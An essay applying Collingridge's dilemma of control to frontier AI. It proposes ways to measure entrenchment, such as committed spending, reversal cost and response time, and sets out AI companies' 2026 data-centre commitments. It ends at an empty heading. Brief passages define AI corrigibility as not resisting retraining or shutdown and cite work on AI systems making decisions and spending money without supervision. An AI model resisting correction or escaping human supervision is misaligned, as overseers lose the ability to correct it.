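# Measuring how quickly frontier AI is becoming hard to correct

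## Collingridge's account of why technologies become hard to correct

David Collingridge was a British scholar of science and technology who studied why societies so often fail to change technologies that turn out to be harmful. His best-known idea is the dilemma of control, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Later writers often call this the Collingridge dilemma, and they now commonly cite it in debates about how to regulate artificial intelligence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), a paper on AI policy, pairs it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

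Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often refer to Collingridge's dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument. In the rest, he explains why some technologies become harder to correct than others. He also makes this process measurable by listing signs that let an observer recognise it before anyone knows what harm the technology does.

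### The car in 1908

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example of the motor car. In 1908 the design and use of cars were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the drain on non-renewable fuel or the effects on social life. Today anyone can see those effects, but changing the car is very hard. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the present one the "control horn". To avoid a harm, people must both know about it and be able to alter the technology that causes it. In his account of the car, people never had that knowledge and that ability at the same time.

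Collingridge thought that most earlier attempts to solve this problem had relied on better prediction. In the standard method, Bayesian decision theory, a planner lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability and a value, and picks the option with the best expected result. A planner in 1908 could not have done this for the car, because no one had foreseen the outcomes that came to matter. Collingridge called this deciding under ignorance, as opposed to risk, where the probabilities are at least roughly known. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people can never prove a theory true and make progress by finding errors in it. Collingridge extended this idea to decisions, arguing that no one can justify a decision about a new technology in advance, so the sensible aim is to find out quickly when it was wrong.

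This is probably too pessimistic about prediction. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that takes the dilemma as its starting point, observes that new machines often do harm in familiar ways, through exhaust gases, waste or the energy they use. The article credits most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over four decades to cases like these, where the technology was sometimes new but the route to harm was familiar. Its list of hard cases includes technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. AI seems to belong in both groups. An engineer can work out a data centre's electricity demand before it is built, but predicting what millions of people will do with a general-purpose model is much closer to the problem of 1908.

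### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes in applying it to AI regulation. Having given up on prediction, he focused on the control side of the dilemma and argued that people should keep a technology changeable for longer by building it up through decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is highly corrigible if people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was mistaken, the mistake costs little, and they can remove those costs quickly and cheaply. For example, a town that leases ten buses for a new route will know within months whether anyone rides them, and can send them elsewhere if not. If it digs a tunnel for the same passengers instead, it cannot move the tunnel and may wait ten years to learn whether people use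 it.

In this definition, control cost is Collingridge's term for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that proved mistaken, excluding the damage the mistake does while it lasts. Response time is how long people take to detect the mistake, decide what to do and carry it out. Genus and Stirling report that when nobody can know the control cost beforehand, Collingridge advised preferring options with low fixed costs, so that less money is lost if the choice turns out badly.

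He gave the same advice in two other forms and held all three to be equivalent. One is to choose systems that are easy to control. He pictured a controller steering a system through unpredictable surroundings by adjusting a few variables, each of which takes time to have an effect. Such a system is easy to control if the controller can respond to errors quickly and little performance is lost in the meantime. The other is to keep options open by maintaining several technical routes, so that society does not rely on any one of them. He could treat these as one idea because steering means correcting one decision after another, and each correction requires an alternative to switch to.

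Collingridge concluded that if the surroundings are unpredictable, the controller cannot choose between two systems by their future payoffs and has to judge flexibility from the system alone. This matters for measurement because an observer could then assess how hard a technology would be to correct without forecasting what will go wrong with it. Collingridge accepted that flexibility is usually expensive, and Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast of the errors it is meant to guard against.

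Collingridge uses "corrigible" to describe a decision and everything that people have since built on it. AI safety researchers call an AI system corrigible if it does not resist when its operators try to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. A system can be corrigible in this sense even if the decision to rely on it is not corrigible in Collingridge's. For example, a model might accept every instruction to shut down while the hospital that runs it has no other way left to schedule its operations.

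### The signs of inflexibility, and nuclear power

Collingridge named four main signs of an inflexible technology: capital intensity, long lead time, large unit size and dependence on special infrastructure. He looked for them in system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. All four often bring economies of scale when a project goes well, but they raise control costs and lengthen response times when it does not. His main case was nuclear power. In a 1983 book on the subject, he concluded that technologies this inflexible do not deserve to be developed.

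Capital intensity is the share of a technology's cost that someone has to pay or commit before it yields anything. A nuclear station is an extreme example, because construction makes up most of its lifetime cost and a half-built reactor produces no electricity. The US Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted 100 reactors that American utilities had ordered and then cancelled by the end of 1982, representing 45 percent of all the commercial nuclear capacity ever ordered in the country. The utilities had spent about $10 billion on them, including $4.2 billion on six reactors that publicly owned utilities were building. Regulators most often put the larger part of such losses on electricity customers and taxpayers rather than investors.

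Lead time is the time from a decision to build until the thing is in use. The longer it is, the further ahead planners have to forecast, and the longer they wait to learn whether they were right. In about half of the American cancellations, the utilities cited lower forecasts of electricity demand. Britain had a worse experience. In May 1965 the Minister of Power told Parliament that the state generating board had invited tenders for a British design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, and was also ready to consider American-style water-moderated designs (Hansard, 1965). The board chose the British design. Work on the first station, Dungeness B, began that year and ended in 1983. By then, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the original construction consortium had collapsed and the cost was four times above budget. The board had ordered more stations of the same family long before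 it could learn from Dungeness B how the choice had turned out.

Lead time does not depend on reactor physics alone, however. Calder Hall, the first British reactor to supply power to the grid, opened in 1956, only four years after the decision to build it, according to the Soft Machines blog post *Revisiting the UK’s nuclear AGR programme*. The same post gives a longer timeline for the fast breeder, a reactor that can make more fuel than it uses. British design studies began in 1951, and a prototype started up at Dounreay in Scotland in 1974. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the growth of nuclear power stalled and the price of uranium collapsed, which removed most of the economic case for breeding fuel. Collingridge argued in his 1983 book that work on the breeder should stop. The government announced in 1988 that it would wind the work down, and the prototype ran until 1994.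 Counting from the accident, the response time was nine years to the decision and fifteen to the shutdown.

Unit size is the smallest amount that someone can sensibly build or cancel at once. According to the Energy Information Administration, the cancelled American reactors averaged about 1,100 megawatts each, while the 39 coal, oil and gas units that utilities cancelled over the same years averaged about 590. If demand turns out 400 megawatts lower than expected, a utility can leave out one small plant, but it cannot build only part of a reactor. Genus and Stirling make the general point that a system of many small units leaves far more options open than one that depends on a few very large ones.

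A technology depends on special infrastructure when it works only with other costly things that have few other uses. For most reactors, the main one is a plant that enriches uranium by raising the share of the isotope that splits easily. Britain had no such plant when it built its first reactors, which made plutonium for weapons, so they had to run on natural uranium. That required graphite to slow the neutrons, and British engineers kept using graphite in Calder Hall, the first commercial stations and the advanced gas-cooled reactor. The US Navy already had enriched uranium and wanted a compact reactor for submarines, so it chose one that used ordinary water. American firms then adapted that design for power stations. Soft Machines concludes that physics limited the range of possible reactors, while military history strongly influenced which ones each country built. By 1965, Britain's existing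 plants and engineers had already determined part of the choice that the minister described to Parliament.

France is a difficult case for Collingridge's account, as he recognised. *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité*, a Works in Progress magazine essay on the French nuclear programme, contrasts France with the United States, where new reactor orders peaked in 1973 and fell to zero in 1979. France began building 37 of its 57 present reactors during the 1970s, and nuclear power now supplies about 70 percent of its electricity. Yet French reactors were just as large, costly and dependent on special plant as those elsewhere. Global Chance's *Nuclear Power*, a critical history, adds that the decision of 1973–74 to build the fleet rested on unrealistic forecasts of electricity demand. Both accounts can be true, because a country can commit itself heavily on a bad forecast and still be glad of the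 result decades later. Signs such as size, cost and dependence on special plant indicate how expensive a mistake would be to correct, but not whether the decision was a mistake.

The American figures are also less damning than they first appear. Utilities cancelled nearly half of the nuclear capacity they had ordered, and the money they lost came to nearly 7 percent of what they spent on building power plants in those years. The losses were large, but they did not stop utilities from changing course. The Energy Information Administration thought many of the cancelled plants would have been worth finishing, so some of the corrections may themselves have been errors. How hard a decision is to reverse seems to depend at least as much on how much has already been spent as on the kind of technology.

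*Social Control of Technological Risks* raises a different objection, that nuclear power has been one of the better-managed dangers of the past forty years. It attributes this partly to the risk being concentrated in a few facilities, which competent organisations run and regulators can watch. Large, concentrated plants may therefore be comparatively easy to supervise even if they are hard to abandon. Collingridge's signs help assess how hard a technology is to abandon, but provide little evidence of how easy it is to supervise.

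### Entrenchment

The four signs describe the plant itself, while entrenchment is the process by which other technologies, firms and institutions adjust to it until changing it means changing them too. The car is again an example. Families move to places that only a car can reach, shops follow them, and the bus loses its passengers and stops running. Each step is reasonable for the people who take it, but adds to what would have to change along with the car. Carmakers also adjust, designing for the roads, fuels and driving habits that have developed. Economists describe much the same process as lock-in.

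Some of this adjustment consists of contracts and political commitments. *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), a study of a British plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, argues that nobody would invest in a large system without them, but that they can also keep an inferior technology in use long after people should have abandoned it. Collingridge also blamed competition, which leads rivals to refine the same technology instead of exploring others, and dogmatic experts and organisations, who shield favoured projects from criticism. Large, centralised systems also tend to suit the governments that pay for them, so warnings about their inflexibility may not deter anyone.

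Collingridge uses the phrase "hedging circle" for a loop in which planners build capacity in case demand grows, and demand then grows to fill it. In the process, people can also lose the alternatives they could have turned to if the main path proved mistaken. The label "loss of hedges" for this result is not Collingridge's.

### Where the signs could appear in AI

The compute cluster is the closest thing in AI to a power station. It is a large set of AI chips, with its buildings and power supply, that a company uses to train or run models. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, lists this dependence on physical infrastructure and complex supply chains as one way AI becomes entrenched. All four signs apply to clusters with little change. An observer can ask how much money a company has promised before a site starts operating, how long the site takes to build, how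 much of it the company could leave out, and what grid connections and chips it needs.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most firms that use one pay for access over the internet and own none of the hardware, so their capital cost is small and their lead time may be only days. For these firms, the thing to look for is entrenchment. A firm may rewrite its software around a model, retrain its staff and stop hiring for the work the model does, and its customers may then come to expect the resulting speed and price. This creates a dependence chain, a series of users and suppliers who would each have to change if the model changed.

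A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them for download, the model has open weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and controls who may use them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek as open-weight releases, and argues that the difference between open and closed models already shapes how people adopt and govern AI. By Collingridge's four signs, an open-weight model looks very flexible, at least for the person who downloads it. A copy costs almost nothing, arrives within hours and runs on hardware that has plenty of other uses, and the user can easily stop using it. But the developer cannot take the copies back. Collingridge based his list on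 reactors, tower blocks and irrigation schemes, and it does not cover a technology that is this flexible for its users but that its developer cannot withdraw.

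## Turning the signs of entrenchment into measurements

Collingridge's signs are things to look for, but they don't measure how much entrenchment there is or how fast it is growing. To find out how quickly frontier AI is becoming hard to correct, someone has to measure the same quantity on at least two dates. Each measurement gives a level, which is how hard it would be to change course on that date, and the change between measurements gives a speed. The level can be high without rising, as with a fleet of old power stations that is hard to replace now but may be getting easier to replace every year as the stations near the end of their lives, and a new industry can still be easy to change while quickly becoming harder to change.

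Published measurements of this kind for AI are hard to find. Papers from 2025 and 2026 that raise the problem mostly cite Collingridge's dilemma or describe lock-in without measuring it. *Expert Assessment*, for example, separates the lock-in of infrastructure and supply chains from the lock-in of thinking and institutions, but quantifies neither. De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, proposes a scale based on the dilemma, but it grades how ready a technology is for detailed ethical scrutiny, not how hard the technology would be to change.

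Some papers come closer to measuring entrenchment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is about people losing influence over their own institutions as AI takes over more of the work. It suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money these systems spend without supervision, but it does not collect the figures. *AI Debris* (2026) deals with the after-effects of failed AI systems and leaves an index of them to future work. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) proposes thresholds for when a model's own character becomes hard to alter, which is closer to corrigibility in the AI safety sense than in Collingridge's.

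*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, gives AI governance a score of 3,981 on a "Tragedy Index", the highest of any case in the paper. The score is less exact than it looks because it depends on five judgements. An assessor grades five conditions from 1 (low) to 4 (extreme), averages the grades, and raises ten to the power of that average, which is 3.6 for AI governance. Grading just one condition a point higher would raise the score by 58 percent. The paper fairly describes the index as heuristic, but an index like this cannot show whether AI became harder to correct from one year to the next. Measuring that change requires quantities that different observers could look up and agree on.

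### Committed emissions as a precedent

Energy researchers have worked with such quantities since 2010, when Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit if it ran for a normal lifetime. They called these "committed" emissions. *Commitment accounting of CO2 emissions* (Davis and Socolow, 2014) extended the idea into yearly accounts for power stations going back to 1950.

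Suppose a device will run for five years and emit one unit of carbon dioxide a year. Ordinary accounts record one unit in each year. Commitment accounts record all five units in the year the device starts, then subtract each one as the device emits it, so that after three years two units remain. If the owner shuts it down after four years, the remaining commitment drops to zero. Davis and Socolow stress that "committed" does not mean inevitable. For each device, they need the year it started, its expected lifetime, its annual emissions and, if it has shut down, the year that happened.

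They found that the world's fossil-fuel power stations had 307 billion tonnes of emissions still to come at the end of 2012, equal to about 22 years of emissions at that year's rate. This total had not fallen in any year since 1950. To measure speed, they took the change in remaining commitments during a year and divided it by that year's emissions. Leaving aside plants that close earlier or later than expected, the ratio is

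Commitment ratio = (new commitments − emissions this year) ÷ emissions this year

The ratio is −1 if nobody builds anything new, zero if new commitments replace the old ones, and positive if the stock is growing. Between 1991 and 2011 it averaged −0.3 in the United States and 3.1 in China. An observer needs both level and speed, because growth can slow sharply while the level is still rising. China's remaining commitments grew by an average of 13.7 billion tonnes a year in 2005 and 2006, but by only 5.3 billion a year in 2010 to 2012.

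The estimate's weak point is the assumed lifetime of the generators. The total is 307 billion tonnes if every generator runs for 40 years, 98 billion if they run for 20, and 578 billion if they run for 60. Davis and Socolow could at least check their assumption against 5,841 generators that had already closed, whose median age at closure was between 32 and 37 years, depending on the fuel.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, counted factories, vehicles and buildings as well as power stations. They estimated that existing equipment commits us to 658 billion tonnes of emissions, with a range of 226 to 1,479 billion depending on how long and how hard owners run it. Proposed power plants would add 188 billion. The 658 billion tonnes alone exceed their remaining budget of 420 to 580 billion for an even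 or somewhat better chance of holding warming to 1.5 °C. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* gives a 64 percent chance of staying below that limit if owners retire carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life. Both studies start from existing equipment but reach different conclusions about warming, so a total of commitments seems to be better evidence of inertia than of any particular outcome.

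Planned projects also need to be counted separately from built ones. *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* estimates that completing every proposed coal project would add 3.6 billion tonnes to emissions in 2030, and that cancelling only the projects still at the planning and permitting stages would avoid roughly 2.1 billion of that. Data centres that a company has announced but not begun building probably also make up much of the headline total and cost the least to cancel.

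Equipment can be hard to replace even if it doesn't last long. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) also estimated the carbon price at which it would pay to scrap a working machine and buy a low-carbon one. The price was about $30 a tonne for coal plants, which last 45 years on average, and over $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars, which wear out much sooner. AI chips may be more like cars than coal plants. If a chip is useful for only a few years, its owner can change course at little cost by waiting until it needs replacing, but may still lose a lot of money by retiring it early.

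Most of this method carries over to AI. An observer can list clusters and contracts one by one, record when each commitment begins and ends, count plans separately from construction, and repeat the count every year. End dates are easier to establish for AI because they are written into leases, whereas a power station's has to be estimated from how long older stations lasted. But the terms that matter most, such as cancellation fees, are often confidential. A larger total is also not necessarily worse, because money committed to a data centre might be well spent, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to a known harm.

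### The formulas, with an invented company

Suppose a company builds and leases compute clusters. At the start of one year it has promised its suppliers and landlords $20 billion in future payments, and a year later the figure is $30 billion. These two totals are its committed spending, and the speed comes from comparing them:

Growth rate = (later amount ÷ earlier amount)^(1 ÷ years between) − 1

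Doubling time = years between × ln 2 ÷ ln(later amount ÷ earlier amount)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The company's commitments are growing by 50 percent a year, so they double in about 1.7 years. By the same formula, the 4 percent annual growth that Davis and Socolow found for power stations between 2000 and 2012 gives a doubling time of about 18 years, and the 9 percent that Tong and colleagues found for all fossil-fuel equipment between 2002 and 2014 gives about eight years. One very large lease can distort the result for a single company, so it is safer to calculate the doubling time from several readings than from two.

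Growing commitments may only mean that the company is growing. To allow for this, an observer can divide them by what the company now spends on equipment and buildings:

Years promised = committed spending ÷ present annual capital spending

If capital spending rose from $10 billion to $12 billion over the same year, the years promised rose from 2 to 2.5. That is an increase of only a quarter, while commitments rose by half, because part of the increase in commitments came from the company's growth. The rest came from committing further ahead, which is closer to what Collingridge was worried about.

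Two companies with equal commitments can still differ in how long they are bound. The locked share after h years covers this:

Locked share after h years = payments due after h years that the company cannot cancel without a substantial fee ÷ committed spending today

"Substantial" needs a fixed meaning, such as more than a tenth of the payment. Suppose $12 billion of the company's $30 billion falls due within two years, and it cannot cancel any of that. Of the $18 billion due later, it can cancel $6 billion for a fee of $0.5 billion, which is under a tenth. The company is then locked into $24 billion, or 80 percent of the total, including $12 billion, or 40 percent of the total, that falls due after two years. Signing longer leases will raise the second share even if the total does not change, and the growth rate would not show this.

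Reversal cost is what the company would lose by changing course now:

Reversal cost = promised payments − savings from cancelling − resale value − value in other uses

Cancelling saves $5.5 billion after the fee. The company expects to sell or sublet $9 billion worth of what it would still have to pay for, and to use another $4 billion worth in non-AI parts of its business. That leaves a reversal cost of $11.5 billion. Money already spent does not count, because it is gone whatever the company decides. The formula also leaves out the income the company would give up, so it measures the cost of getting out of the contracts, not the whole loss from stopping.

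This formula gives a figure close to zero for a firm that only rents access to a model, because such a firm has promised very little. Its costs lie in replacing what the model does, so the approach of Erickson et al. fits better. They compare the full cost of a substitute with the running cost of what it would replace. For a firm, this would be the cost of new software, retraining and hiring, minus what it saves on model fees.

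The last two measures are about time:

Response time = time to detect the mistake + time to decide what to do + time to carry it out

Response ratio = response time ÷ time in which AI capability doubles

Response time runs from when a mistake begins to have effects until its correction is complete, so it includes the time before anyone notices. Suppose a fault in a widely used model takes 8 months to discover, regulators and companies take 6 months to agree on a remedy, and replacing the model takes 10. The response time is 24 months. If AI capability doubles every 6 months, the ratio of response time to doubling time is 4, and by the time the correction is complete the newest systems are 2⁴ = 16 times as capable as when the trouble began. A rule designed for the old systems may no longer suit the new ones.

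This ratio can worsen even if institutions do not slow down. If the doubling time falls to 4 months and the response still takes 24 months, the ratio rises to 6 and the factor to 64. The ratio depends on how capability is measured, since capability has no natural unit. An observer has to name the measure, such as the length of task that a model can finish, and use the same one each time.

### A company's flexibility and society's

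All of these measures depend on whose point of view the observer takes. Suppose the invented company transfers a cluster lease to another AI developer. The company is free of the lease, but the same chips go on doing the same kind of work and using the same electricity. If society's mistake was building too many AI clusters, the transfer hasn't corrected it. Commitment accounting for emissions avoids this problem because it counts devices regardless of who owns them, so a coal plant's commitment stays the same when its owner changes.

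The same contracts can therefore produce two very different reversal costs. In the table, the change of course is a move away from AI clusters altogether, and prices are a rough guide to the labour and materials they pay for.

| Invented company, $ billion | Cost to the company | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Promised payments | 30 | 30 |
| Savings from cancelling | −5.5 | −3 |
| Resale value | −9 | −2 |
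| Value in other uses | −4 | −4 |
| Reversal cost | 11.5 | 21 |

Society saves only $3 billion from the cancelled orders because suppliers have already made half of the goods, and in this example nobody else wants them. The cancellation fee doesn't count because it only moves money from the company to its suppliers. Of the $9 billion in resales, $7 billion comes from other AI developers, so only the remaining $2 billion counts. Similarly, when regulators divided the cost of the cancelled reactors between American utilities and their customers, they decided who paid but did not make the half-built plants any more useful.

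Resale prices also depend on how many companies are selling. A company that leaves the market on its own can sell its chips to competitors at a good price, but if a fault affects the whole industry, many companies will be selling and few will be buying. A reversal cost based on today's second-hand prices will then be too low in the case that matters most to society.

The social figure isn't right for every correction, though. If the mistake was letting a careless operator run a cluster, transferring it to a competent one corrects the mistake, even if the cluster keeps running at full power. Whoever makes the measurement has to specify which correction they mean before deciding what to subtract.

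Response times also differ. The company sees falling sales within months and has a strong incentive to act. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. Society is therefore likely to take much longer to detect harms than the company takes to detect falling sales. Even if a company corrects its own mistakes quickly, an observer can infer little about how soon anyone would correct a harm to outsiders.

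### Croy's two objections

Croy doubts that calculations like these can guide decisions early enough to help. One of his objections is that nobody can know the cost of correction while a technology is young. He divides this cost into the cost of monitoring, the cost of the error while it lasts and the time it takes to correct. He points out that in 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, because people had neither the instruments nor any reason to think of doing so. He argues that advice to choose the most corrigible path is useless to someone who cannot tell which path that is. He finds it ironic that Collingridge puts his hopes in the early years of a technology, when these costs are hardest to measure.

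De Jong similarly argues that to make a technology adaptable, engineers need some idea of what it might have to adapt to. She adds that adaptability cannot remove every harm. If large quantum computers can break the encryption that now protects data, no adjustable setting will fully remove that risk, because it comes from the computers' basic capability.

This objection weighs more on some of the measures than on others. A company can know its payment dates and cancellation terms on the day it signs, without knowing what harm its clusters might do. It can also estimate resale values, though less reliably. Collingridge was therefore right that an observer can learn a good deal about flexibility from the system alone. The detection part of response time is harder to measure in advance, because nobody can say how long it will take to notice a harm that nobody has imagined. The best available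 guide is how long detection took in earlier cases. In the cases that *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews, regulation often lagged behind and then caught up. Manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The article counts this as success only where the environment could withstand the delay.

Croy's other objection is that flexibility is worth only the losses it prevents. Mistakes will happen, but they may be rare or trivial, and a developer who spends heavily on being able to correct them could be wasting money. When a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. He also rejects the advice to keep as many options open as possible. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and the number left is practically infinite, so developers should consider how many desirable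 options remain, which requires some prediction.

His logic seems right. A reversal cost of $21 billion is no reason to avoid a project if there is almost no chance that anyone will want to reverse it. Economists have a way of working out how much prediction a decision-maker needs.

### Option value in a two-period choice

The economics papers *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes wrong when a decision is irreversible and more information will arrive later. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied related ideas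 to business investment in their 1994 book, treating the chance to invest as an option that a firm uses up by investing.

An invented example shows the effect. A bank wants computing power for an AI service for two years. It can build a cluster with no resale value for $100 million, or rent the same capacity for $60 million a year with the option to leave after the first year. The service is worth $70 million to the bank in the first year. In the second year, it is worth $90 million if it works well and $10 million if it has a serious flaw. The bank thinks these two outcomes are equally likely and will know which is true before the second year begins. The example leaves out interest for simplicity.

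| Result for the bank, $ million | Works well | Serious flaw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 60 | −20 | 20 |
| Rent for one year and stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rent for both years regardless | 40 | −40 | 0 |
| Rent, and continue only if it works well | 40 | 10 | 25 |

A bank that forgets it will learn something compares only the first three rows and chooses to build. If it expects to learn, it also considers the last row and chooses to rent, which costs more per year but lets it skip the second year's payment if that payment would be wasted.

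Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that economists attach two values to this flexibility. Arrow, Fisher and Henry's "quasi-option value" is what learning adds once the bank has chosen not to commit itself, which in the example is 25 − 10, or $15 million. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the gain over the best plan that ignores both learning and later choices, which is 25 − 20, or $5 million. Renting gains the bank only $5 million because learning first has to make up the $10 million by which building would otherwise have been better than renting for a year. A report that quotes an option value for keeping AI plans flexible therefore has to specify which of the two it means.

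The calculation needs two probabilities, one of which is the chance of a serious flaw. Renting is better whenever this chance is above 40 percent, but a bank that ignores learning would keep building until the chance reached 62.5 percent. The bank only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below 40 percent. That is much less than Croy suggests a decision-maker must know, but more than Collingridge thought anyone could know.

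The other is the chance of learning in time. Renting loses much of its advantage if the bank might still not know whether there is a flaw when the second year begins. With even odds of a flaw, renting beats building only if the chance of finding out within the first year is more than two in three. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. Response time matters because the right to cancel after one year is worth little to a bank or government that takes three years to notice the flaw.

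The same calculation includes the cost of reversal. Suppose the bank could sell its cluster after the first year for $20 million if the service proved flawed. Building would then bring in $25 million on average, the same as renting. If the bank could sell the cluster for more, it should build. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that when an investor can undo an investment completely, uncertainty has no effect on when to make it. But the buyer might well be another AI company. A good resale market could therefore lead the bank to build a cluster that stays in use for AI whatever the bank learns about its own service, so the bank's flexibility would add to society's commitments.

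Waiting has drawbacks too. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where delaying emission controls avoids spending that might be hard to recover but lets irreversible warming build up. Similarly, a government that holds back data centres keeps its freedom to change course, but patients or businesses that AI would have helped may lose years they can't get back. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, adds that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and can mean missing an opportunity altogether. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution in irreversible investments holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between the present and the future.

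The value of waiting can be small or large, and the OECD found few estimates of it from real decisions. In one, on tropical forest in Costa Rica, uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In another, which surveyed 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn more first was worth over 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. These results are too far apart to justify assuming a figure for AI in advance.

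Unlike the car's early critics, the bank could also list what might go wrong and say roughly what it would cost. Even without knowing the chance of a flaw, it could compare the worst outcome of building, a $20 million loss, with the worst outcome of renting, a $10 million gain. Option value cannot show how much flexibility is worth buying against harms that nobody has thought of. Croy's own proposal requires less foresight. He would require only that some of the alternatives under development always be easy to correct.

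## Money already promised to AI data centres

Capital intensity, the first of Collingridge's signs, is also the easiest to look up for AI. The quarterly reports (10-Qs) that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission disclose large payments the companies have promised but not yet made. By October 2026, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion, some of it under 30-year leases, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). How much harder this makes AI to correct depends on when the payments fall due and how much the companies could avoid paying or get back.

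### Spending, orders, leases and power contracts

Companies forecast their yearly capital spending, which is what they pay for property and equipment such as land, buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the 2026 forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. These forecasts are not binding, and a company can change its own without paying anyone a fee. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

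A purchase commitment is a contract to buy something later. It stays off the buyer's balance sheet until the supplier delivers (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*). It can be a routine order, which the buyer can usually cancel, or a long-term supply agreement, which reserves part of a supplier's production for years ahead. In its 10-Q for June, Alphabet (2026) reported $707 billion in "fixed or guaranteed" payments under contracts with more than a year to run, most of it for supply agreements covering computing equipment and components.

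A lease that has not started is an agreement to rent a building that the landlord often still has to finish. Alphabet's leases of this kind have non-cancellable terms of one to 26 years. The tenant still depends on the landlord. An article by btw.media on Meta's leases notes that signing a lease does not supply a building with electricity, and that Meta does not disclose how well its contracts as a whole protect it against late delivery.

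A take-or-pay contract requires a customer to pay for a minimum amount of energy whether or not it uses any. Suppose a company agrees to buy $50 million of electricity a year for 20 years and to pay for at least 80 percent of it. If it closes the data centre after five years, it still owes $40 million a year for the remaining 15, or $600 million, unless it can resell the power or pay a smaller fee to leave.

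Take-or-pay contracts and leases therefore bind a company the longest. Supply agreements can bind it just as firmly but for less time, while routine orders bind it much less. The same servers can appear in a forecast, then in an order, and then in capital spending when they arrive, so adding this year's capital spending forecast to the $3 trillion would count some of them twice.

### The position on 30 September 2026

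The figures below for Alphabet, Meta and Amazon come from Sean's summary of their September filings. The capital spending forecasts come from Fitzgerald. Microsoft does not publish a total for its purchase commitments. The row for Microsoft and Oracle is Bloomberg's total minus the figures for the other three companies.

| $ billion | Purchase contracts | Leases not started | Total | Capital spending forecast, 2026 |
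|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 | 1,054.9 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 454.5 | 355.7 | 810.2 | 135–145 |
| Amazon | 254.4 | 164.9 | 419.3 | 220 |
| Microsoft and Oracle | about 270 | about 650 | about 920 | 170 (Microsoft only) |
| Bloomberg's total | 1,900 | 1,300 | 3,200 | |

The remainder is a rough figure, because Stanciuc gives Bloomberg's figures only to the nearest $100 billion and Bloomberg may have counted slightly different items. Still, it suggests that leases make up most of what Microsoft and Oracle have promised. Leases are 44 percent of Meta's total and 12 percent of Alphabet's.

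The companies also count their commitments differently. Meta counts only contracts that it cannot cancel, and Amazon leaves out routine orders that it can generally cancel, but Alphabet includes open purchase orders. Where a price or quantity can vary, Meta and Amazon count the least they might have to pay. Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay under its multi-year contracts, so its lead over the others is probably smaller than it looks. Alphabet's and Meta's totals are also too low in one respect, because they leave out energy contracts with no fixed volume. Meta's run for nine to 25 years.

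Some of the money is not for data centres. Alphabet's total includes content licences, Meta's includes hardware for its Reality Labs division, and Amazon's includes digital content and software. Bloomberg may also have counted some computing twice. Much of what Meta has promised is rent for other companies' cloud capacity. If Meta rents from Oracle, and Oracle leases the building it uses to provide that capacity, Bloomberg's total includes both Meta's payments to Oracle and Oracle's payments to its landlord.

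Bloomberg's total is also not a reliable measure of how quickly promised spending is growing. Its July count of about $2.4 trillion covered only four companies and left out Oracle. Following one company over time is safer.

### Alphabet's commitments over a year

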